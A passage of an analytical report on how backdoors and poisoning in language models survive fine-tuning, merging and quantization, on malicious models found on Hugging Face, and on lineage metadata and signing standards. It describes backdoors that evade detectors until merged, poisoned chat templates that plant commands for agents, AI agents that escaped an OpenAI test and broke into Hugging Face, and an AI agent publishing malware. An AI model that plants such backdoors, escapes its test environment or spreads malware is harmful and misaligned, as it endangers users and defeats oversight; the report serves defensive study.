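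The strengthened versions had extra training before release to embed the backdoor more firmly and keep clean training from counteracting it. The team did this without the developer's data but knew what kind of task the developer had in mind. The results for the 30-billion-parameter model probably overstate the danger. Planting the ordinary backdoor reduced the number of benchmark problems it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, so a developer who compared it with the original would be unlikely to choose it.

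Cui and colleagues put Qwen and Llama models through two rounds of fine-tuning, first on clean examples of the task the backdoor targeted, then on unrelated tasks. Ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effect, while one designed to persist kept over 99%. Replaying old training data or freezing part of the model, which some developers do to keep it from forgetting earlier skills, also tended to preserve the backdoor.

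The equation covers only a single step, and its prediction failed in one of their tests. The test used the sentiment of film reviews, and the cosine between the clean and backdoor gradients was 0.20 for an ordinary backdoor. A positive cosine means clean training should have strengthened the backdoor, but its success rate fell from 100% to 70%. Cui and colleagues measured the gradients only at the model's last layer, which may explain the difference.

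A user is unlikely to notice a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt. After the model was fine-tuned on news classification, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base.

### Safety training

Safety training can remove only the bad behavior that trainers see, and a model with a backdoor behaves well until the trigger appears. This probably also explains why reinforcement learning had so little effect in the programming experiment, since nothing in the developer's tasks triggered the backdoor.

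Whether a backdoor survives later training depends on what it does. Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned the pretraining of models with up to 7 billion weights. A backdoor that produced gibberish survived later training, but one that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. A likely reason is that safety data contains many refusals of harmful requests and little that relates to gibberish.

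In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried a simplified form of safety training on models they had taught to switch from English to German at a trigger. They fine-tuned the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. The test favored the defense because the trainers knew that the behavior to remove was switching to German.

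### How many poisoned documents it takes

The same study is better known for finding that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size it tested, while 100 were too few. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained a trigger followed by random text, so a successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

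Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and fitted a formula to the success rate:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

Here n is the number of records in the dataset and p the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned records in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could also fit their data, but the results themselves clearly show a weak dependence on dataset size.

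Larger models offer no obvious protection either. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion weights on 1,000 clean records and 10 poisoned ones, to make them mention something the attacker had chosen, such as a country or a year, whenever they wrote a poem. The attack worked 39% of the time on average across all models and 16 versions of the attack, with no consistent relation to model size. Eleven of the models exceeded 70% under the version that worked best on them.

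For poison of this kind, the arithmetic of dilution tracks the wrong quantity. Its w_i, the weight of the filtered data in the new mixture, can be small for two reasons. The maker may have added a lot of clean text, which lowers the share of poison and leaves the number of poisoned documents unchanged, or may have kept only part of the source, which lowers the number too. If s_i is again the fraction of bad records that passes the filter, and f_i the fraction of the filtered source that the maker keeps, the number of poisoned documents after k steps is

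N_k = N_0 × (s_1 × f_1) × (s_2 × f_2) × … × (s_k × f_k)

and the amount of clean text does not appear at all. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 poisoned documents. A filter removes half of them, and the next maker mixes everything that is left with nine times as much clean text. The share falls by a factor of 20, but 500 poisoned documents remain. After a second step of the same kind, the share has fallen by a factor of 400 and 250 documents remain, which was enough in the experiment. If the makers had instead kept a random tenth of the filtered source each time, only two or three would be left.

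Draganov and colleagues found an exception to this rule. For preferences hidden in ordinary text, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. Clean data can still weaken a backdoor if the model trains on it after the poison, though mixing clean text in with the poison hardly helped. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia on clean text, the language-switching backdoor faded roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took much more training than the last. Fine-tuning poisoned Llama models on 100,000 clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. The team notes that it did not show any attack surviving realistic post-training.

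### Poison left in public discussions

Someone who wants to poison a web crawl also has to get the text into it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied one possible route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. Of 181,857 pages in a recent crawl, 3.4% had comments. In simulations, about 72% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters used for an open training dataset. An attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of success, so placing 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would take about 190,000 attempts.

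The target of 250 in that estimate comes from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words). The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them might have much less effect.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on such text to make them favor one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus, without a trigger. They then gave the models ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The table covers models whose pretraining text was 0.1% poison. It shows how much more often they ranked the favored company's answer as more likely, compared with clean models of the same size.

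| Model size | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Instruction tuning therefore reduced the effect of poisoning most in the largest models, whereas in *Sleeper Agents* larger models kept their backdoors better. The two studies used different behaviors and methods, so they don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule about model size. Models kept a larger percentage of the shift at lower poison rates. With 0.001% poison, the largest model kept 21% of an 11.2-point shift. However, each company pair had only 20 test questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

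The shifts before instruction tuning fit the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data. The 65-million-parameter model at a poison rate of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were both trained on a little under 300,000 tokens of poison, and their shifts were similar, at 9.5 and 11.1 points.

Filters also remove some kinds of poison better than others. Some dataset makers have a model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues did this, the gibberish attack disappeared, but about two thirds of the false or biased claims survived.

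### Merging and adapters

Averaging B with another fine-tuned copy of C halves what B's fine-tuning added, so a merge should weaken a backdoor. Arora, He and colleagues proposed merging as a defense for this reason in *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024). Their main experiment used BERT, an older and much smaller language model, trained to classify film reviews. They planted five kinds of backdoor, with success rates between 82% and 100%. Averaging each backdoored model with one clean model lowered the rates to between 35% and 66%.

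Averaging all six models together worked better, although five of them had backdoors. Each backdoor's changes counted for only a sixth of the result, and attack success rates fell to between 4% and 48%. The clean model gave the attacker's answer by mistake in up to 41% of the same tests, so even the higher figure overstates the backdoors' effect. *Lethe* (2025) uses a similar idea for larger models, merging the suspect model with one that the defender has fine-tuned on a small clean dataset.

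Both defenses rely on a clean common ancestor. All of Arora and colleagues' models started from the same clean copy of BERT, and the backdoors came later. If C itself has the backdoor, a partner fine-tuned from C probably has it too, so this defense is least useful against the backdoors that the most descendants share.

There is less evidence about adapters. An adapter can't erase a backdoor from the base model's weights, though it may hide or weaken the effect. Adapters can also contain backdoors themselves. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier work in which malicious adapters kept their backdoors after merging with harmless ones. A user who has a malicious adapter as a separate file can remove it and get the base model back exactly, but can't do this if someone has merged the adapter into the weights and published only the result.

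### Behavior that appears only after a change

In the attacks described so far, the backdoor was active at release, so a tester who happened to try the trigger would have found it. Some recent attacks produce a model that behaves normally even when given the trigger, and misbehaves only after someone modifies it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, built a backdoor that merging activates. Before merging, their versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 8 or 9 billion weights, complied with none of the harmful test requests, with or without the trigger. After merging with one or two ordinary models from the same family, they complied with 86% to 96% of the requests that contained the trigger. The result held for three merging methods. For comparison, the team adapted an older attack that is active from the start.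 In Llama, it worked 48% of the time before merging and 5% to 47% of the time afterward.

Chen and colleagues explain this in terms of a boundary between weights that give safe answers to the trigger and weights that don't. The released model lies just on the safe side, and merging moves it across. If a merge shifts the weights by at most ρ, the released model must lie within ρ of the boundary. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to leave a model that close by accident.

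A published detector did little better than chance at identifying triggered requests before the models were merged, but identified them almost perfectly afterward. The merged Llama models also complied with 8% to 18% of harmful requests that had no trigger, compared with 2.5% for a clean merge, so an ordinary safety test might have raised suspicion.

Attackers can exploit quantization in a similar way. Quantization is meant to preserve behavior, so an ordinary backdoor will probably survive it. But rounding turns every value within a small interval into the same number, so two models that differ at full precision can become identical once quantized. One of them may behave well even though the shared quantized version does not. *Mind the Gap* (2025) demonstrated such attacks on three models and nine varieties of GGUF, a format that people often use to run models on their own computers. The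 person who makes the GGUF file is often a volunteer with no connection to the original model who uploads the harmful version in good faith. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) considers other formats, which users commonly apply themselves after downloading a model.

Fine-tuning can also activate hidden behavior when the attacker did not plan for fine-tuning. *All-in-One* (2026) describes an attack on Llama-3.1-8B designed for other kinds of modification. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, two forms of hidden behavior appeared within 100 steps, with success rates of 71% and 93%. Both remained high after 1,500 steps. On CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises, one form never appeared, and the other reached 14% before falling to zero. The researchers don't know which data will activate the behavior,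 so a user can't avoid it through their choice of dataset.

A clean test result for C is therefore weak evidence about B, D or E. The firm that uses E would learn more by testing E after the last change to it. Even that test may miss a backdoor, because the firm doesn't know the trigger, and researchers have proved that no practical test can find certain backdoors.

### Distillation and longer chains

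Distillation is the operation least likely to pass on an ordinary backdoor to the student model, because the prompts rarely contain the trigger. Chaudhari and colleagues found that a bias that needs no trigger can grow in the student. Sun and colleagues cite newer work by Chaudhari's group in which harmful patterns in a model's written reasoning carried over to unrelated tasks. This matters because many datasets now include the teacher's reasoning along with its answers.

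Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through two rounds of further training, as did Cui and colleagues, and most of the other experiments stopped after one. Real chains can be much longer, since some language models on Hugging Face are five or more steps from the root of their family.

The loss measured in one step doesn't reliably predict the loss in the next. The 7-billion-parameter programming model lost four fifths of the effect in the first step and nothing in the second. Assuming that every step leaves a fifth of the effect, so that only 0.03% remains after five, could therefore underestimate what survives. The order of steps probably matters too. Fine-tuning before quantization might spoil an attack that depends on exact rounding, while later training might remove something that a merge activated. A chain like the one from C to E, with fine-tuning, merging and quantization in turn,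 would need its own experiment. A success rate of zero partway along it would not show that the backdoor was gone, since Chen and colleagues' models also scored zero until someone merged them.

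## Incident reports from public model hubs

Researchers planted every backdoor in those experiments themselves. The best evidence of what real attackers do comes from security analysts who find something malicious on a hub and analyze it. Their reports are usually reliable about how an attack worked. They are much weaker evidence of how common an attack is, because analysts mostly find what their tools are built to detect, and many of them work for companies that sell those tools. The reports often use "backdoor" for ordinary software that gives an attacker remote access to a computer. Here the word keeps its earlier meaning of behavior tied to a trigger.

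### Five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories

On November 26, 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models from two accounts. By November 27, the five models had 2,428 downloads in total.

All five were GGUF files, meant for running models on users' own computers. Besides weights, a GGUF file usually contains a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the text the model reads. A template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

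An account called Mir2k published two of the models, each with a Windows program attached to the end of the file. The file's header lists where each block of weights begins and ends, and software that runs the model ignores anything after the last block, so the model worked normally. The template contained an instruction for the model to start every answer with a line of code for PowerShell, a Windows command tool. Pasting that line into PowerShell would extract and start the hidden program. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), a summary of Düzgün's findings, reports that the program could, among other things, steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency.

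The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of one small model with no hidden program. When a message contained the words "What is", the model's template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script, aimed at any agent with access to PowerShell. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its function is unknown.

A phrase in the input sets off hidden behavior in timdedid's models, much as it would in a model with a learned backdoor, but these models had not learned the behavior. Düzgün's cleaning tool removes such templates and extra bytes without changing the weights, so a learned backdoor would survive it.

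The 2,428 downloads Hugging Face counted probably represent far fewer victims, since one person can download a file more than once and loading one of Mir2k's files did nothing by itself. Mir2k had also uploaded both files with clean templates, on November 22 and 24, and added the malicious instruction only on November 26. People who downloaded the files before then got the hidden program without the instruction that would start it. Anyone who inspected the template on November 25 would have found nothing wrong and would have had to check again the next day to find the change.

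### Tracing the most downloaded model

Mir2k's most popular file accounted for 1,488 of the downloads. Its name, Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF, implies a chain of three models. Alibaba released Qwen3.5-9B, an account called huihui-ai modified it, and Mir2k converted the result to GGUF.

An "abliterated" model has had its weights altered to stop it from refusing requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July with this or a similar label.

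The link from Alibaba's models to huihui-ai's is well documented. Featherless, a company that runs models for customers, lists Qwen3.5-9B as the source model on its page *Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated* (2026). huihui-ai's notes on Ollama, another site for downloading models, also describe its Qwen 3.5 models as uncensored versions of Alibaba's.

The link from huihui-ai to Mir2k rests only on the name of Mir2k's repository, which the uploader could choose freely. The link is plausible, because the file worked as a chatbot and converting an existing model is much easier than making a new one. But ThreatRoundup reports that Mir2k also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected to come out soon, which makes the name less reliable as evidence. Comparing the file's weights with huihui-ai's would settle the question.

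Mir2k added the malware at the last step. Even if both links are real, neither Alibaba nor huihui-ai had anything to do with it. The upstream sources provided a working model and a name that people searched for. A perfect lineage record would have listed the two earlier models correctly but would not have revealed the malware.

If someone converted Mir2k's GGUF file to another precision, the software would normally drop the malicious bytes at the end, because it writes out the weights again, but it would usually copy the malicious template. Models in other formats keep the template in a separate file, which people who fine-tune a model often publish unchanged with the new weights. A poisoned template could therefore spread through a chain of models without any training. That seems unlikely to have happened here, since the files were online for less than a week and people rarely build on quantized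 models.

One copy of timdedid's model, not Mir2k's, remained available after the removal. According to the German report *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026), Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, but Ollama still offered timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber that day, with 173 downloads. The file's fingerprint exactly matched the malicious one. The two sites have separate libraries, so removing a model from one does not affect the other.

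### What the scan left unexamined

Five malicious repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but that figure covers only what Malspark looked for. According to ThreatRoundup, the scan read 572,184 chat templates without running any of them. Hidden programs can be detected by comparing a file's size with the size its header implies, and neither check involves querying a model.

A learned backdoor would pass both checks. It slightly changes the values of the weights, so the file still has the right size and structure. Searching the weights for known malware wouldn't help either, because a backdoor isn't a program and has no standard form. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports 226,310 GGUF repositories alone, with 2.56 petabytes of weights. To look for backdoors in them, someone would have to run each model on many inputs without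 knowing the trigger.

The security company Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, reported a much higher count. By May 2026 it had examined more than four million models and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them (The Next Web, 2026). That is about 1.3% of the models, thousands of times Malspark's rate. The two figures are compatible because "suspicious" is a far looser standard than "malicious". Neither is an estimate of learned backdoors.

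Hugging Face's virus scan would not have helped with Mir2k's most popular file. Cornelißen notes that, according to the hub's documentation, the scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. A model with nine billion weights takes up at least 4.5 gigabytes, even at 4 bits per weight.

### Counterfeit models

Many attackers don't include a working model. In October 2026, Pluto Security described 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts. Antipov (2026) explains in a Russian news report, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, that the repositories were disguised as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The attackers targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics chips.

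The attack relied on the trust_remote_code setting, which lets a repository's own Python code run when somebody loads the model. Some legitimate models need it because their structure is unusual. In this attack, the code ran before any weights loaded. The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained a script but no real model. The script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a system process and deleted rival miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the server.

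That repository had 28,412 downloads by October 28, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged it because they looked for known malware and dangerous file types, and its harmful code was ordinary Python. Pluto found the first wave of repositories only because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face removed the accounts, and 19 new repositories appeared within days. When Antipov's report came out, a copy of the main repository was still available from another account.

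Similar counterfeits appeared throughout the year. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes one from March that stayed up for at least three days. In May, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) exposed an imitation of an OpenAI tool. The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing software.

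The imitation reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspicion that someone inflated these numbers to make the repository look trustworthy. If so, the download count can't be used to measure the damage.

In November, the security company JFrog caught an AI agent publishing fake models. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the first was supposedly a version of Meta's Llama but contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. The program ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and sent the agent's secrets to Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim.

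These cases involve trust in a stranger rather than transitive trust, because the victim downloads directly from the attacker. A counterfeit without weights also can't affect other models through inherited weights. It could still harm people who build on a popular model if the stolen passwords included the model maker's login and the thief used it to replace the model, though none of the reports describes this.

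### Abandoned account names

Programs normally refer to a model on Hugging Face by its account and repository names. If the owner deletes the account and someone else registers the same account name, the new owner can publish a different model at the old address. In a 2025 demonstration by security researchers, programs that still used the old reference loaded the replacement model. Hive Security calls this namespace hijacking and lists it among five ways of attacking model hubs.

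This is much closer to transitive trust than a counterfeit is, because the victim doesn't have to search for anything or make a bad choice. A company may use a program that somebody wrote years ago, which fetches a model that a third person published. If that person leaves the hub, the company's supplier changes even though neither the company nor the programmer has done anything.

Lineage records have the same weakness. The base_model field identifies a parent by name, so after a takeover it would point to the wrong model even though the entry was correct when written. The surveys found that nearly 5% of the models listed as a source for others have had their pages deleted. This figure doesn't measure how many are open to takeover, because most of the owners may still have their accounts.

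Users can protect themselves against later changes to a file, like Mir2k's, by recording the exact version and fingerprint of the copy they first used, as Cornelißen also recommends. If the file at that address changes, its fingerprint will no longer match the recorded one. A matching fingerprint only shows that the file hasn't changed, so it doesn't help someone whose first copy was already malicious.

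### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

People who download from a hub also trust the hub to deliver what the uploader published. In July 2026, intruders used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded datasets, both of which let a dataset run code on the company's machines. The intruders then collected passwords and keys and moved on to other internal systems. Datasets can therefore carry harmful code, just as model files can.

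The company announced on July 16 that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). It made a stronger claim about its published software packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run), saying it had verified that they were clean. The company issued the notice three days after cutting off the intruders' access, without explaining how it had checked millions of repositories.

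Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. One commentary, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, stresses how limited the findings are. The intruders had obtained write permissions, but Hugging Face found no unauthorized change to its software that reached users, and no changes to databases from the machines it examined. The investigators identified five customer datasets that the intruders had accessed.

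The intruders were AI agents that had escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for solutions to the test. They had no apparent reason to poison anyone's model, so the fact that they didn't is weak evidence about what an attacker with the same access and a different goal would have done. The finding of no tampering also covers only changes made during the intrusion, so a model that was already bad when its owner uploaded it would count as untampered.

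If an intruder replaced a model on the hub, comparing the download with a fingerprint on the same site might not reveal it, since the intruder could perhaps change the fingerprint too. A signature made with a key that the hub does not hold would be harder to forge.

### Whether learned backdoors spread in the wild

None of these incidents involves a learned backdoor, so none shows one spreading from a public model to its derivatives. To confirm such a case, someone would have to show that a public model misbehaves when given a trigger, that its clean ancestor doesn't, and that a model derived from the public one responds the same way. They would also need some sign of intent, because models have many odd reactions that nobody planned.

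The lack of such a case may mean that the attack is rare, or that people aren't detecting it. How much the silence says depends on the chance of detection. If n backdoored models exist, and each independently has a probability d of somebody finding and reporting it, then the probability of no reports at all is

(1 − d)^n

If d is 50%, there is only a 3% chance that five such models would all go unreported, but if d is 1%, there is a 61% chance that even 50 would.

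For learned backdoors, d is probably low. Analysts noticed the attacks above because of strange files, malicious scripts and the attackers' carelessness. A model with a learned backdoor has an ordinary file and makes no suspicious connections. If a coding model writes an insecure line when it sees a trigger, the programmer will most likely take it for a normal mistake. Hugging Face's scanners missed the counterfeit Qwen2 models even though anyone could read the models' code, so there is little reason to expect scanners to catch flaws that nobody can read.

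The main reason to think learned backdoors are rare is that attackers have little motive to use them. The attackers in these reports mainly wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or computing power, and ordinary malware gets those quickly. Pluto estimated that the main wallet in the Qwen2 campaign had received about $5,000, which wouldn't justify much research. A learned backdoor takes training, may weaken in the next round of fine-tuning and can damage the model, as Zhan and colleagues found with their largest one. Mir2k only had to add a few lines of text to a template to get a model to print a malicious command, and could do it after people had begun downloading the file.

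Poisoned templates are a useful comparison for learned backdoors because they went from demonstration to real attack. Düzgün notes that the company Pillar Security demonstrated the attack in July 2025. Malspark searched the whole hub 16 months later and found five examples, all less than a week old. Hugging Face may have removed earlier ones, but the attack doesn't seem to have been widespread and overlooked. Learned backdoors are harder to make, so thieves probably use them even less.

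That argument doesn't apply to an attacker who wants lasting influence over one company's model and can wait. Such an attacker would have good reason to prefer a learned backdoor and would take care to stay out of reports like these.

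## Lineage metadata standards and how far they are used

If someone confirmed a learned backdoor in a popular base model, every firm using a model from a public hub would want to know whether its own model descends from it. The publisher probably couldn't tell them, since none of the publishers in the case reports had a list of people to notify. With a good lineage record, each firm could check for itself. Hub pages hold some lineage information, but mostly in free text and optional fields that many uploaders leave blank. Several groups have therefore designed fuller records that software can read. In practice, these records need to let the small firm in the invented chain start from E, the model it downloaded, and trace back to A, the teacher model that wrote part of the training data.

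### The invented chain in SPDX and CycloneDX

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, a guide that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 other agencies, names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two formats in wide use. Both began as ways to list the parts of software and now also cover models and datasets.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, describes each item as an element and connects elements with relationships. Version 3.0.1 has separate kinds of element for models and datasets (SPDX, 2024). SPDX's *RelationshipType* lists 59 relationships, which read almost like sentences, such as "B trainedOn M". A candidate for version 3.1 raises the number to 76, according to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026). SPDX released the candidate in January for testing only and warned that features might still change (SPDX, 2026). SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) listed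 no final release by mid-October, so 3.0.1 remains the version to rely on.

CycloneDX, a standard from the security foundation OWASP, is at version 1.7. It records a component's parents in its pedigree section. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives the example of a text-to-speech model whose pedigree names a base model for predicting phonemes. The entry links to the base model's card and to a record of how its makers built it.

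The whole invented chain fits into either format.

| Link | SPDX 3.0.1 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| E comes from D | E descendantOf D | D among the ancestors in E's pedigree |
| D comes from B and another copy of C | D descendantOf both | Both among D's ancestors |
| B comes from C | B descendantOf C | C among B's ancestors |
| B learned from M | B trainedOn M | M among the datasets in B's model card |
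| M includes S | M descendantOf S, or M contains S | S among M's ancestors |
| S uses the prompts in P | S descendantOf P | P among S's ancestors |
| A wrote the answers in S | A generates S, or a build with A as input and S as output | A as an input in the formulation of S |

The last row is the most awkward to record. SPDX has no relationship specifically for teachers, but "generates" fits well enough. That link starts at A, whose developer probably doesn't know about S, so the maker of S has to write it and keep it with S's record. Describing the generation run as a build takes more work but is clearer, because the record then lists the prompts and the teacher as inputs and the dataset as the output. CycloneDX has a similar section, called the formulation, that describes how a component was made. Listing A among S's ancestors would be simpler but would wrongly suggest that S is a modified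 copy of a model.

A reader could therefore get from E to A in both formats, provided that five different makers each fill in the right field.

The route would still not distinguish fine-tuning, merging and quantization, because SPDX uses "descendantOf" for all three. Hugging Face's own model pages do distinguish them. The difference matters to anyone worried about a backdoor, since some backdoors fade during fine-tuning and others appear only after a merge. The makers of D and E can explain what they did in a comment or a build record, but a program that only follows the links will miss a comment.

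### What a valid record can leave out

Neither format requires a record to name a parent. An SPDX record for a model must give its name, version, supplier, release date, download location and main purpose. According to SPDX's *AI*, the record also needs two statements about the license to conform to the part of the standard that covers models. The maker of E could meet these requirements without mentioning D.

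The maker of B also doesn't have to use "trainedOn". SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* is a free-text field whose suggested contents include the training data and techniques such as fine-tuning. A person can read a dataset's name there, but a program can't reliably trace that name to the dataset. By contrast, SPDX has separate numerical fields for the energy used in training, fine-tuning and running a model.

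CycloneDX requires even less, only a type and a name for each component. Training datasets are recorded in the model card, which the version 1.7 definitions reproduced in the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard* recommend for every model but do not require.

File hashes are also optional in both formats. Without one, E's record identifies D by name, version and perhaps an address. Like the base_model field, it can then end up pointing to a different model from the one E's maker used. A hash of D's weights would reveal the change, but it wouldn't help the firm find the original.

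SPDX handles missing information about parents fairly well in principle. If C's developer trained it from scratch, they can link it to a special element, NoneElement, which means that no parent exists. A developer who doesn't know the parent, or would rather not name it, can use NoAssertionElement instead. Each relationship can also carry a note on whether the list of sources is complete. These options would resolve the ambiguity of an empty parent field on a hub page. But they are also optional, and a developer who doesn't bother to name the parent is unlikely to record that it is unknown.

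CycloneDX can mark a list as complete, incomplete or unknown. Its pedigree section also allows for variants "where the exact relation may not be known" (Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree*). This would suit cases like the two quantum models in the leaderboard threads, which looked related although nobody could show how.

If an upstream item has no record, whoever builds on it can write a short one. For A, this is easy in CycloneDX, which requires only a name. It is harder in SPDX, which also requires a download location, and that makes little sense for a model that people can use only through its developer's website. In either format, the maker of S can record that A wrote the answers but can't list A's training data, because A's developer hasn't published a list.

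Both formats let a record link to other records instead of repeating them. That keeps files short, but the firm depends on every linked record staying online. SPDX can store a hash of the linked record so the reader can detect a substitution, but the hash is also optional.

### Croissant and the Data and Trust Alliance standards

Croissant, from the engineering consortium MLCommons, describes datasets in a form that search engines and training software can read. MLCommons released version 1.1 in January (*Croissant Format Specification*, 2026) and advertises it as adding provenance "for complete data lineage" (MLCommons, 2026).

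It borrows its terms from PROV-O, an older web standard for describing where things came from. The maker of M can write that M "wasDerivedFrom" S, and the maker of S can write that S "wasDerivedFrom" P. Another term, "wasGeneratedBy", links a dataset to an activity such as a web crawl or a round of cleaning. A third, "wasAttributedTo", links it to whoever was responsible for it, which can be a person, an organization or a piece of software, so it could be used to name a teacher model.

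Makers can apply these terms to the whole dataset or to individual resources within it, which makes the terms more useful than a plain list of parents. If M's record shows which of its files came from S, someone who learns that S is poisoned can delete those files and keep the rest.

A reader could therefore use Croissant to trace M back to A, and more naturally than with SPDX. But the firm that uses E must first trace it back to M through D and B, which are models, and Croissant doesn't describe models. Lineage would be "complete" only for a reader who already knew which dataset to look up, and only if every maker had filled in the terms.

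The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM, published its Data Provenance Standards for businesses that buy and exchange data. Version 1.0.0, from 2024, groups its fields into source, provenance and use. One field gives the location of the records for any datasets from which the current one derives, so a reader can trace the data's lineage one record at a time. Another describes how the data was collected or generated, which can show that a machine produced it, but no field is specifically for the model's name. In 2025 the standards body OASIS set up a committee to develop the standards further.

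Many of the other fields concern consent, confidentiality, licenses and the countries where a company may store or process the data. Corporate buyers usually want to know whether they may legally use a dataset, and these fields reflect that. Such a buyer probably has a contract with the supplier and can refuse to pay if the record is missing, while someone who downloads M from a hub can't.

### What a signature proves

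The metadata described so far consists of claims about origin. When E's record names D as its parent, the reader knows only that somebody wrote this down. A record can also come with proof that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, or with evidence of how the file was made. People often confuse these three things, and the word "signed" makes a record sound more reliable than it may be.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a model-signing tool, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signer can use a private key, a company certificate or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity such as an email address and records the signature in a public log. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature. The check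 fails if even one byte of the weights has changed or a file is missing.

Signing would help against someone who breaks into the hub or takes over an abandoned account name, provided that the user's software accepts only the original signer's signature. It wouldn't have stopped Mir2k, who could have signed the files containing the malware. The signature would have been valid, because a signature shows only who signed the files and that they haven't changed since.

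The same limit applies to signed bills of materials. According to CISA, an author's signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterward. The information may still be wrong. If E's maker mistakenly believes that D is a merge of B and some other model, and signs a record saying so, the signature is still valid.

A signature also covers only one model in a chain. If C's developer signed C, that signature doesn't match B, because fine-tuning changes the weights, so B's maker has to sign B separately. The firm at the end can verify the signature on E without learning anything about C. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they named no algorithm, so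 it isn't yet known whether the weaknesses affect the schemes used to sign models.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project and now at version 1.2, comes closer to providing evidence of how a file was made. It defines a build record, a form of attestation that contains the hash of the output, the identity of the system that ran the build, the instructions it followed and the inputs it used. At level 1 the record only has to exist. At level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3 the service must also keep the signing key out of reach of the person running the build, so that they can't forge the record.

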